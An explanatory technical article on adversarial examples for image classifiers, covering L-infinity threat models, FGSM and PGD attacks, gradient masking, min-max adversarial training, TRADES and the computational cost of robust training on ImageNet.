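# Adversarial training with L-infinity PGD at scale, and whether feature denoising adds robustness

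## Adversarial examples, L-infinity attacks and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. For example, a person still sees a dog in the altered photograph, but the classifier labels it an aeroplane. In adversarial training, developers defend against this by generating such images throughout training and teaching the network to classify them correctly. In 2018 Xie, Wu and colleagues, in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, used this method on a large collection of photographs. They also added "denoising blocks", layers meant to filter the attacker's noise out of the network's internal features, and credited the blocks with part of the robustness they measured. Judging that claim means comparing results that differ by a few percentage points, so it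 matters a good deal how researchers measure robustness.

Research in this area often uses three image collections and one family of networks. MNIST holds small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 holds 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, with a test set of 10,000. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 for validation, in 1,000 classes. A ResNet, or residual network, is an image classifier in which each group of layers adds its output to its own input; the number in a name like ResNet-152 counts the layers. Results on one collection are weak evidence about another. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, consider ImageNet much harder to defend than CIFAR-10, and MNIST much easier.

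### The L-infinity limit

An attacker who could repaint the whole picture would always win, so the problem needs a limit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual definition: x′ is an adversarial example for a natural image x if the distance between the two is at most ε and the model misclassifies x′. (Some papers also require that the model got x right.) Under the L-infinity distance, only the largest single change counts:

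$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

A colour image stores three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. If a value is 120, an attacker with ε = 4/255 can set it anywhere from 116 to 124, with 8/255 from 112 to 128, and with 16/255 from 104 to 136. These values of ε are about 1.6%, 3.1% and 6.3% of the full scale. The attacker can change any number of values, and normally changes nearly all of them. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) kept ε to 16/255 or less because people see such changes only as slight noise, "if perceived at all". A limit of half the scale would let the attacker turn any image solid grey, so no classifier could do better than guess.

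The original case for this limit came from the precision of digital images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that an 8-bit image discards all detail finer than one level in 255, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. A limit of 16 levels goes well beyond this argument, and its justification is more convenience than realism. Carlini and colleagues call such limits "highly limited" as a picture of real attacks, since a real attacker might rotate the photograph instead. They still defend using them, because the limits are exact and a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail under looser conditions too.

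*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) treats it as well established that testing against L-infinity attacks alone does not guarantee robustness to attacks under other distances, such as those that change a few pixels a lot. Even robustness to L-infinity attacks is still "largely unsolved", according to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who call it a "toy" problem in *Position*.

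### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows the mechanism with almost no machinery. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and chooses between two classes by the sign of that score (leaving aside a constant term). If the attacker adds a change η to the image, the score becomes

$$w^\top(x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

To push the score up as far as the limit allows, the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε. Each term then contributes ε times the absolute size of its weight, and the total shift is

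$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w^\top \eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

The limit per value stays the same however large the image is, but the sum grows with the number of values. A 224×224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If the weights average 0.001 in absolute size, changing one value by one level moves the score by only about 0.001, but changing every value by one level, each in the harmful direction, moves it by about 150.

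Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect than an attack that uses the signs of the weights. When the direction of each change is random, most of the contributions cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift is only about 0.4 (0.001 times the square root of 150,528).

The same sum determines the distance to the decision boundary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the smallest ε that can flip a linear classifier's decision as the absolute score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. In the example above, a change of two levels is enough to flip the decision for an image with a score of 300.

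Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. The worst-case change raised its error to 99%. Each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the full scale, which is a large limit, but most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or white, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

### One step and many steps: FGSM and PGD

Deep networks are not linear, but an attacker can treat one as linear close to a given image. Training minimises a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network with weights θ gives the true class y of image x a low probability. Backpropagation, the routine that computes how the loss responds to each weight, can just as well compute how it responds to each pixel value. That list of responses is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For a small change, the loss rises by roughly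 the gradient times the change, summed over all values, so the gradient now plays the part that the weights played above. The best move within the limit is again a full ε in the direction of each sign:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this attack as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The sign function returns +1, −1 or 0 and discards the size of each gradient component, so an input value with little influence on the loss moves as far as one with great influence. This makes sense under an L-infinity limit because changing one value doesn't reduce how much any other can change. The attack requires only one gradient computation.

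Its weakness is that it assumes linearity. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart do not lie in the same linear region of a network, and that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. This is evidence against linearity as a full explanation of adversarial examples in deep networks, though many small changes can still add up to a large one. It also suggests that a single long step will often miss adversarial examples.

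Kurakin and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tested the Inception v3 classifier on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved its accuracy at ε = 2, the smallest value they tried, but hardly lowered it further until ε passed 32. An attack made of many small steps fooled the classifier more often than FGSM did at every ε below 48.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard attack of this many-step kind. It takes a small step, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and repeats:

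$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest edge. For an L-infinity limit, this means clipping each value separately so that it stays between x − ε and x + ε and between 0 and 255. PGD-10 means ten such steps. The method is called descent, although the attacker raises the loss, because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

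Kurakin and colleagues started their attack from the clean image, while Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a random point inside the allowed range. The gradient can be misleading near the clean image, and a random start helps the attack move away from it. To check how strong the attack was, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They tested only small images, and the conjecture assumes that PGD runs until the loss levels off.

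Suppose one value in one pixel is 120 in the clean image and ε = 16, so the attack can move it between 104 and 136. The random start puts it at 109. If raising the value increases the loss at every step, a step size of 1 takes it to 136 after 27 steps. Step 28 would take it to 137, but the projection sets it back to 136, where it stays until the 30-step attack ends. In a real attack, the sign of the gradient may flip along the way because the other pixels have also changed, and the value then moves back down.

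The allowed range is 32 levels wide, so 30 steps of size 1 nearly cross it. A value that starts at 104, the edge opposite its target, reaches 134. Ten steps of size 1.6 cover only 16 levels, half the range, so a value that starts at 109 ends at 125, and one that starts at 104 ends at 120, where it was in the clean image. If random starts are spread evenly over the range, about 94% of values can reach the edge they are moving toward in the 30-step attack, and 50% can in the 10-step attack. Xie and colleagues trained with 30 steps of size 1, and their shortest test attack used 10 steps of size 1.6.

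FGSM and PGD are still the reference attacks in work as recent as *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026).

### What the attacker aims at and what the attacker knows

The formulas above describe an untargeted attack, which raises the loss on the true class and succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack picks one wrong class and lowers the loss on that class by replacing y with the target and stepping against the gradient. According to Kurakin and colleagues, targeted attacks are useful on ImageNet because many of its 1,000 classes are similar, so an untargeted attack can succeed with an uninteresting error, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another.

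Forcing a network to predict a chosen class is harder than causing any error, so targeted attacks are easier to withstand than untargeted ones. Athalye and colleagues explain that targeted success is therefore more informative in an attack paper, while untargeted robustness is harder for a defence paper to show. Xie and colleagues drew each target at random from the ImageNet classes and counted an image as correct if the network still gave the true class. A randomly drawn class is usually very different from the object in the photograph, so the same networks would probably score lower against an untargeted attack of equal strength.

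Carlini and colleagues note that targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes works better in practice than a single untargeted attack, because lowering confidence in the correct class and raising confidence in a particular wrong one are different searches. They recommend using both kinds of attack.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and so can compute its gradients. A transfer attacker has no such access, and builds the adversarial example on a substitute network in the hope that it also fools the real one. This works surprisingly often. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one MNIST network normally and another on FGSM examples. Examples they built on the second network produced a 40.9% error rate on the first, and examples from the first produced 19.6% on the second. (Other attackers query the real network and work from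 its answers, without any substitute.)

Transfer attacks are still the weaker threat. Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks they tried and 64% against transfer attacks. Carlini and colleagues want defenders to assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the defence, as cryptographers do. They reason that a defence that survives white-box attacks also survives weaker attackers, while surviving transfer attacks does not show that it can survive white-box ones.

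### Reading a robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share after an attack has altered each image. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, write it for a classifier C, an attack A with limit ε, and N test images as

$$\mathrm{Acc}(C, A_\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[C(A_\varepsilon(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

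where the bracket counts 1 when the classifier is right and 0 otherwise. The attack appears in the formula, and that is the source of most of the trouble in this field. What one would like to know is the share of images for which no allowed change causes an error. Checking every allowed change is out of the question, so researchers run an attack and count the survivors. Some of these survive only because the search missed the change that would have fooled the network. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true one, and a better attack can only bring it down. Mathematical proofs of robustness for particular images do exist, but in 2019 Carlini and colleagues judged that the best defences without proofs often had far higher estimated robustness than anything researchers could prove.

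Gradient masking is the worst case of a failed search. The network's gradients are missing, random or misleading, so PGD fails to find adversarial examples that exist, and the network wrongly appears robust. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that had been presented at a single 2018 conference as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

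Some of the defences cleaned up the image before classifying it, with a step that had no usable gradient. An attacker can get around this by running the cleaning step as normal on the forward pass, then computing gradients as if the step left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough, because the cleaned image nearly equals the original. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not rely on gradient masking, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε of about 8/255.

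Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms:

- a one-step attack does better than a many-step one;
- an attack without gradients does better than a white-box one;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD missed;
- a larger ε does not raise the attacker's success;
- an attack with no limit at all still fails on some images.

Any of these is a reason to distrust a result, but their absence is weaker evidence that the result is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* against treating the list as a sufficient test, because it does not describe every case of masking.

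Even without masking, a robust accuracy reported on its own means very little. Xie and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-152 that had no denoising blocks, using ε = 16/255 and random targets. Its accuracy was 52.5% under a 10-step attack and 39.2% under a 2,000-step attack. Its clean accuracy was 62.32%, compared with 78.91% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

Comparisons between defences are fragile for the same reason. Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 defences and found that the ranking of two defences could change with ε or the number of steps, so a comparison at one setting does not establish which is more robust. Their ImageNet tests used 1,000 images, which gives an accuracy near 50% a margin of sampling error of about three percentage points either way. That is as large as many of the improvements that defence papers report. Xie and colleagues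 avoided this problem by testing on all 50,000 validation images.

Carlini and colleagues ask authors to report every attack setting and to check whether doubling the number of steps lowers accuracy further. They say that with step size 1 and ε = 8/255, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally stop improving within 100 or 1,000 steps. When several attacks are used, they count a model as robust on an image only if every attack fails. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that later became the standard test, applies this rule.

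## The theory and procedure of training on PGD examples

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues generated their training examples with FGSM. Mądry and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD and wrote the procedure as a single optimisation problem.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on average over images x and labels y. In the version of Mądry and colleagues, an attacker alters every image first:

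$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner problem, inside the bracket, is to find the allowed change δ that raises the loss on this image the most while the weights stay fixed, which is also the aim of an attack. The outer problem is to choose weights that keep the average of these worst losses low. Problems of this shape go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1930s and 1940s studied decision rules that minimise the largest risk.

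The objective is attractive because a low value comes with a guarantee. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class. If the worst loss on an image is below 0.69, that probability stays above one half under every allowed change, so no attack within the limit can succeed on that image. But the guarantee requires the true maximum loss, and PGD only finds a lower bound on it.

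For a linear classifier the attacker's largest shift of the score is known, so the true maximum is easy to write down. With labels y of +1 and −1 and the logistic loss,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \log\big(1+e^{-y\,w^\top(x+\delta)}\big) = \log\big(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x\,+\,\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|}\big)$$

FGSM reaches this maximum in one step, as *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) confirms for linear and logistic regression. A larger sum of absolute weights now raises the loss, so training favours a few dependable inputs over many weak ones. Deep networks have no such formula. Their loss has many local maxima in δ and many local minima in θ, and no known method is guaranteed to find the global maximum or minimum in reasonable time.

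### The training loop

In practice, training alternates between the two problems:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within its allowed range.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take K steps of PGD on each image.
4. Compute the loss of the altered images against their true labels, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.
5. Move the weights a small step against this gradient (stochastic gradient descent, as in ordinary training).
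6. Go to the next batch and attack it afresh, using the new weights.

Mądry and colleagues used one random start per image in each batch. They saw no benefit in restarting, since each image gets a new start in the next epoch. Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. With seven steps (K = 7), an update takes about eight times as much computation as in ordinary training, which is manageable on CIFAR-10 but difficult on ImageNet.

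### Danskin's theorem and where it fails

Step 5 treats the altered image as a constant, even though the worst-case change depends on the weights. Why can we ignore this dependence?

Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one image after change δ, and φ(θ) for its maximum over all allowed changes. Suppose g is differentiable in θ, with a gradient that varies continuously, and suppose a single change δ* attains the maximum. Then

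$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

Intuitively, a small change in the weights either shifts δ* slightly, which hardly changes the loss near a peak, or leaves δ* where it was, at the edge of the allowed range. In both cases, the gradient at the worst-case image equals the gradient of the worst-case loss.

Mądry and colleagues discuss two ways that deep networks break these conditions. First, most networks contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the slope jumps at zero. They argue that these jumps occupy a set of measure zero and that training will never land on one in practice. Second, PGD finds a local maximum instead of the global one. They address this by restricting the attacker to a smaller region in which the local maximum is also the global one. The theorem applies within that region, so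 the update makes progress against the example that PGD found, but not necessarily against the worst case. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) is stricter. It argues that the version of the theorem that covers non-smooth networks needs at least one truly optimal solution to the inner problem, and that a poor solution can give a zero gradient, which stalls training.

When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the gradient at one of them may not give a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed this by counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproving a corollary by Mądry and colleagues that the gradient at any maximiser gives such a direction.

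Training on the one adversarial example PGD finds can increase the worst-case loss. Suppose two different changes to the same image give losses of 5 + 2a + b and 5 − 2a + b, where a and b are weights. At a = b = 0, both losses are 5. If PGD finds the first change, the gradient is (2, 1), and a descent step of 0.1 times that gradient moves a to −0.2 and b to −0.1. The first loss falls to 4.5, but the second rises to 5.3, so the worst-case loss increases. Using the average of the two gradients, (0, 1), would have lowered both losses to 4.9.

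Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties cause a similar problem. If the second loss had started at 4.9, the maximiser would be unique and the theorem would apply, but the same step would still raise the worst loss to 5.2. The step would have to be less than a third as long to lower the worst loss. There is also reason to expect near-ties. In the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher reports that attacks on one image from different starting points end far apart but with similar losses.

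Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected update that combines the gradients from several adversarial examples of the same image. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains how to weight them. On CIFAR-10, the corrected update raised robustness faster early in training. Ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation (a layer that rescales features using the statistics of each batch), which most image classifiers use. Latorre and colleagues add that current theory cannot explain this.

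The convex case may provide part of the answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) sets out that when the loss is convex in the weights, the gradient at any one maximiser is a valid subgradient. Subgradient steps can raise the loss for a while and still converge if the steps shrink. A deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, so this argument is only suggestive. The main support for step 5 is that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily throughout training in the runs of Mądry and colleagues.

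### How close PGD comes to the worst case

A falling loss on PGD examples is evidence of robustness only to the extent that PGD finds perturbations close to the worst case. The main evidence that it does is the tight clustering of losses over 100,000 random starts. Mądry and colleagues also found that PGD was reaching distinct maxima. These were about as far apart as random points in the allowed range, at angles close to 90°, and the loss dipped along the straight line between them. There seem to be a great many maxima, all with about the same loss. That loss was much lower on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones.

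They conjectured from this pattern that no gradient attack does much better than PGD. They compared this to cryptography, where researchers consider only attackers with limited computing time.

If PGD runs from 100,000 random starts find no unusually high maximum of the loss, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points lead PGD to one. This tells us a lot about PGD but rather little about the image, because the runs would probably miss a high maximum that PGD almost never reaches. Mądry and colleagues say they cannot rule out such isolated maxima. Their conjecture concerns only what attackers can find, and one counterexample from a better gradient attack would refute it.

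Their own results also show that attacks reaching similar losses can have different outcomes. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD-40 was 93.2% with one random start and 90.4% with 20. When an image is close to being misclassified, a small difference in loss can determine whether the attack succeeds.

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy loss can also miss an adversarial example. Suppose one allowed change leaves the true class with a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes with 0.30 each. The loss is 0.92, and the network still classifies the image correctly. Another change gives the true class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.50. The loss is lower, at 0.80, but the network is now wrong. The attacker picks the first change and fails. This cannot happen when the worst loss is below 0.69, but for many images in a difficult dataset it is higher.

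Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that replacing the error rate with a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy voids the guarantees of the min-max objective. In their alternative, the attacker maximises the gap between a wrong class's score and the true class's score, while the defender still minimises cross-entropy. The flaw is real, but fixing it produced networks only about as robust as those from standard adversarial training. The networks did avoid robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images declines late in training while the training loss keeps improving. A possible reason for the lack of a large gain in robustness, given in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), is that although no convex loss is a safe substitute for the robust error rate on every data distribution,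 the distributions on which the substitution fails are rather atypical.

Proofs that the whole procedure works cover only much simpler cases. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora prove that the PGD attack converges for two-layer networks if the attacker's loss is modified. Their guarantee for training from start to finish also assumes that the classes are linearly separable.

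### The first results and the role of network size

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 0.3 of the full scale, about 77/255, and trained a small convolutional network on PGD-40 examples with steps of 0.01. After ordinary training, the same network had 99.2% accuracy on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM. After adversarial training, it had 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under PGD-100 with 20 random starts, the strongest attack they tried.

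Mądry and colleagues then examined this network and found that it used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer. Each had a single non-zero weight, so it worked as a threshold. Changes to a dark pixel that are too small to reach the threshold have no effect on later layers, which suits MNIST's nearly black-and-white images. When they built these features into a network by hand and skipped the adversarial training, PGD made it misclassify every test image, so the filtering helped only when the network had learned it through adversarial training.

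CIFAR-10 was much harder. They used ε = 8/255 and seven steps of size 2/255, so an attack could move a pixel value by at most 14 levels within an allowed range 16 levels wide. They trained a ResNet and a version with layers ten times as wide, each in three ways. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Training examples | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unaltered | 92.7 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
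| Standard | FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard | PGD-7 | 79.4 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Wide | Unaltered | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wide | PGD-7 | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

The FGSM rows show why the choice of attack in the inner problem matters. These networks classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, but PGD still fooled them every time. FGSM produces such a narrow range of examples that the network can learn to recognise them, a failure called label leaking. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM was a reasonable attack to train against at small ε, where the loss is often close to linear.

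They also concluded that robustness needs larger networks. A simple boundary may separate the images themselves, but a robust one must also not cross the box of allowed changes around any image, so it has to be more complicated. On MNIST they started with a tiny network, with 2 filters in the first layer and 4 in the second, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but under PGD training they collapsed and predicted the same class for every image.

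Training can produce such a collapse because it can lower the adversarial loss. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30 on every image, whatever the attacker does. A network too small to separate the attacked images will often have a higher loss if it makes confident predictions, since the attacker can make those predictions wrong.

On CIFAR-10, width had a more uneven effect than the general claim suggests. The wide PGD-trained network beat the standard-width one by 7.9 points in clean accuracy but by only 2.1 points under PGD-20. Still, a two-point gain is large enough to confound a comparison between architectures if one also has more parameters.

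### TRADES: separating accuracy from robustness

The standard objective trains only on attacked images and leaves the balance between clean and robust accuracy to chance. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made that balance adjustable. They start from an identity:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The robust error is the share of images that the network misclassifies under at least one allowed change. It is the sum of the natural error (the share the network gets wrong without any change) and the boundary error (the share it gets right but that lies within ε of its decision boundary).

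Their toy example shows how much natural and robust accuracy can conflict. Points are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

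Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big]$$

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, the attacker tries to make the prediction for x′ differ from the prediction for x, whether or not either is correct, and the defender tries to keep them the same. This pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The second term doesn't use the label, so unlabelled images can contribute to it.

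The inner loop is almost the same as before, except that Zhang and colleagues add a little random noise to x before the first step. Without the noise, PGD would start at x′ = x, where the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero, so it would never move. A typical current setup, as in *SORA* (2026), measures the difference between predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, uses PGD-10, and sets 1/λ to 6.

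Zhang and colleagues prove that a loss of this form bounds the robust error from above, and that no bound that holds for all distributions can be tighter. The proof covers two classes and assumes the inner maximization is solved exactly. The working algorithm handles many classes, approximates the maximum with PGD, and uses λ to compensate for a function it drops from the bound. So the theory is a good motivation for TRADES, but it does not certify any network trained this way.

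Their sweep over λ is the clearest picture of the trade-off. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 of the full scale, about 8/255, and tested it with PGD-20:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Raising the setting from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5. On MNIST, with ε = 0.1, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the same range.

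With a larger network and 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% under PGD-20. Zhang and colleagues list the network of Mądry and colleagues at 87.30% and 47.04%. With 1/λ = 1, TRADES was ahead on both measures, at 88.64% and 49.14%, so the improvement does not come only from trading clean accuracy for robustness. However, the training recipes also differed (TRADES used ten PGD steps instead of seven, for instance), and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of those details.

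### Why robustness costs clean accuracy

The usual explanation, as Zhao describes it, is that an accurate classifier can draw on many weak features that a robust classifier has to ignore. Suppose an image has 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label (+1 or −1) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them is nearly useless, but averaging them shrinks the noise to 0.01 and leaves the signal at 0.03, so the sign of the average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who changes each feature by 0.06, which is tiny next to the noise, can flip the signal to −0.03 and make the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. If the image also has one strong feature that is right 90% of the time and that no small change can flip, a robust classifier should rely on that feature alone, which limits its clean accuracy to 90%.

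Whether real images force this choice is still in dispute. In *On the Tradeoff between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) point out that well-known examples of the conflict concern linear classifiers, which may be too rigid to be both accurate and robust. They study classifiers that can take any shape and ask how far the best robust decision boundary lies from the most accurate one. The distance is at most proportional to ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and at most proportional to the square root of ε if it has corners. This result does not cover the stripes example, whose stripes get narrower along with ε, because it assumes that the data distribution is fixed and that class probabilities vary continuously.

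This is encouraging for large networks only in principle. To extend the result to a finite training set, Morris and colleagues assume that the number of samples grows like 1/ε raised to a power at least 1.5 times the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, and ε = 8/255, the number of samples has thousands of digits.

A flexible classifier does not eliminate the loss of accuracy either. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) measures how much worse a classifier does under attacks of limited Euclidean distance than the best possible classifier on clean data. In the worst case over the distributions considered, this excess error has two parts. One shrinks as the training set grows. The other depends on the size of the attack and the shape of the boundary, and remains even if the distribution is fully known.

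The reason is much the same as with the stripes. Where the correct label flips over a short interval, a classifier can ignore the flip and make errors on clean inputs, or follow it and leave the nearby points open to attack. There are also attack sizes at which a classifier that learns the clean task at the best possible rate must learn the robust task at a worse one.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) prove in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that, for two-class problems, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more samples than ordinary learning in the worst case over data distributions. They compare the learner with the most robust classifier available, so their result limits the extra data needed for robustness but not the loss of clean accuracy. The guarantee does not cover plain adversarial training, because choosing the classifier with the lowest robust error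 on the training set can fail even when a perfectly robust classifier is among the options. Their method trains many classifiers this way, each on a random subset of about half the data, and combines their predictions by vote.

In practice, clean accuracy still falls as networks become more robust, though some of that loss may be avoidable. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that varying the attack strength on training images close to the decision boundary had very little effect on the trained network's robustness.

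## What adversarial training costs on ImageNet and how the cost has been cut

ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and a 224×224 photograph has 49 times as many values as a 32×32 one. One pass over the training set (an epoch) therefore involves about 1,250 times as much data, and PGD multiplies the computation further. The first researchers to try adversarial training at this size limited the computation by attacking each image with a single step.

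### One-step training in 2016

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with 50 machines, each of which processed 32 images at a time. They replaced half of these images with adversarial versions and gave the adversarial half less weight. For a batch of m images, k of them adversarial, the loss was

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}} L + \lambda \sum_{\text{adversarial}} L\Big)$$

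With m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3, the adversarial images carried 23% of the total weight. They made each one by taking a single step of size ε toward the class that the network gave the lowest probability. They drew ε at random for every image, up to 16/255, because networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that value.

Adversarial training raised accuracy against one-step attacks at ε = 16/255 to 73.9%, from 29.5% with ordinary training, while clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. But the same attack run in 20 small steps cut accuracy to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. Even at ε = 2/255 the gain was small (29.1% against 23.3%). Accuracy against one-step attacks was about the same at ε = 2/255 as at 16/255. Athalye and colleagues later listed this pattern, in which a larger ε does not help the attacker, as a symptom of gradient masking.

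Kurakin and colleagues also found the label leaking that Mądry and colleagues later saw on CIFAR-10. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label or took many steps.

They also tried training on many-step examples, but this took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. They suggested that such training might require much larger networks. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes another disappointing attempt, by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow in 2018. It used 53 GPUs (graphics processors) and 10-step PGD, and the baseline network kept only 3.1% accuracy under a targeted 20-step attack at ε = 16/255. Xie and colleagues succeeded later in 2018 with 30 steps and more than twice as many GPUs.

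### Counting the cost of a PGD step

Xie and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes about n times as much computation as ordinary training, where n is the number of PGD steps. Shafahi and colleagues also count the weight update, which gives n + 1, or 31 for 30 steps.

Both counts are too high in principle, because an attack step needs less computation than a weight update. Take one layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The forward pass needs one multiplication. The backward pass normally needs two of about the same size: one for the gradient with respect to the layer's input, which the layer before it needs, and one for the gradient with respect to the weights. With the forward pass as the unit, an ordinary training step costs 1 + 2 = 3. The attacker has no use for the weight gradients, so an attack step costs 1 + 1 = 2. Relative to ordinary training, n attack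 steps and one weight update cost

$$\frac{2n+3}{3} = 1+\frac{2n}{3}$$

This comes to 7.7 for 10 steps and 21 for 30.

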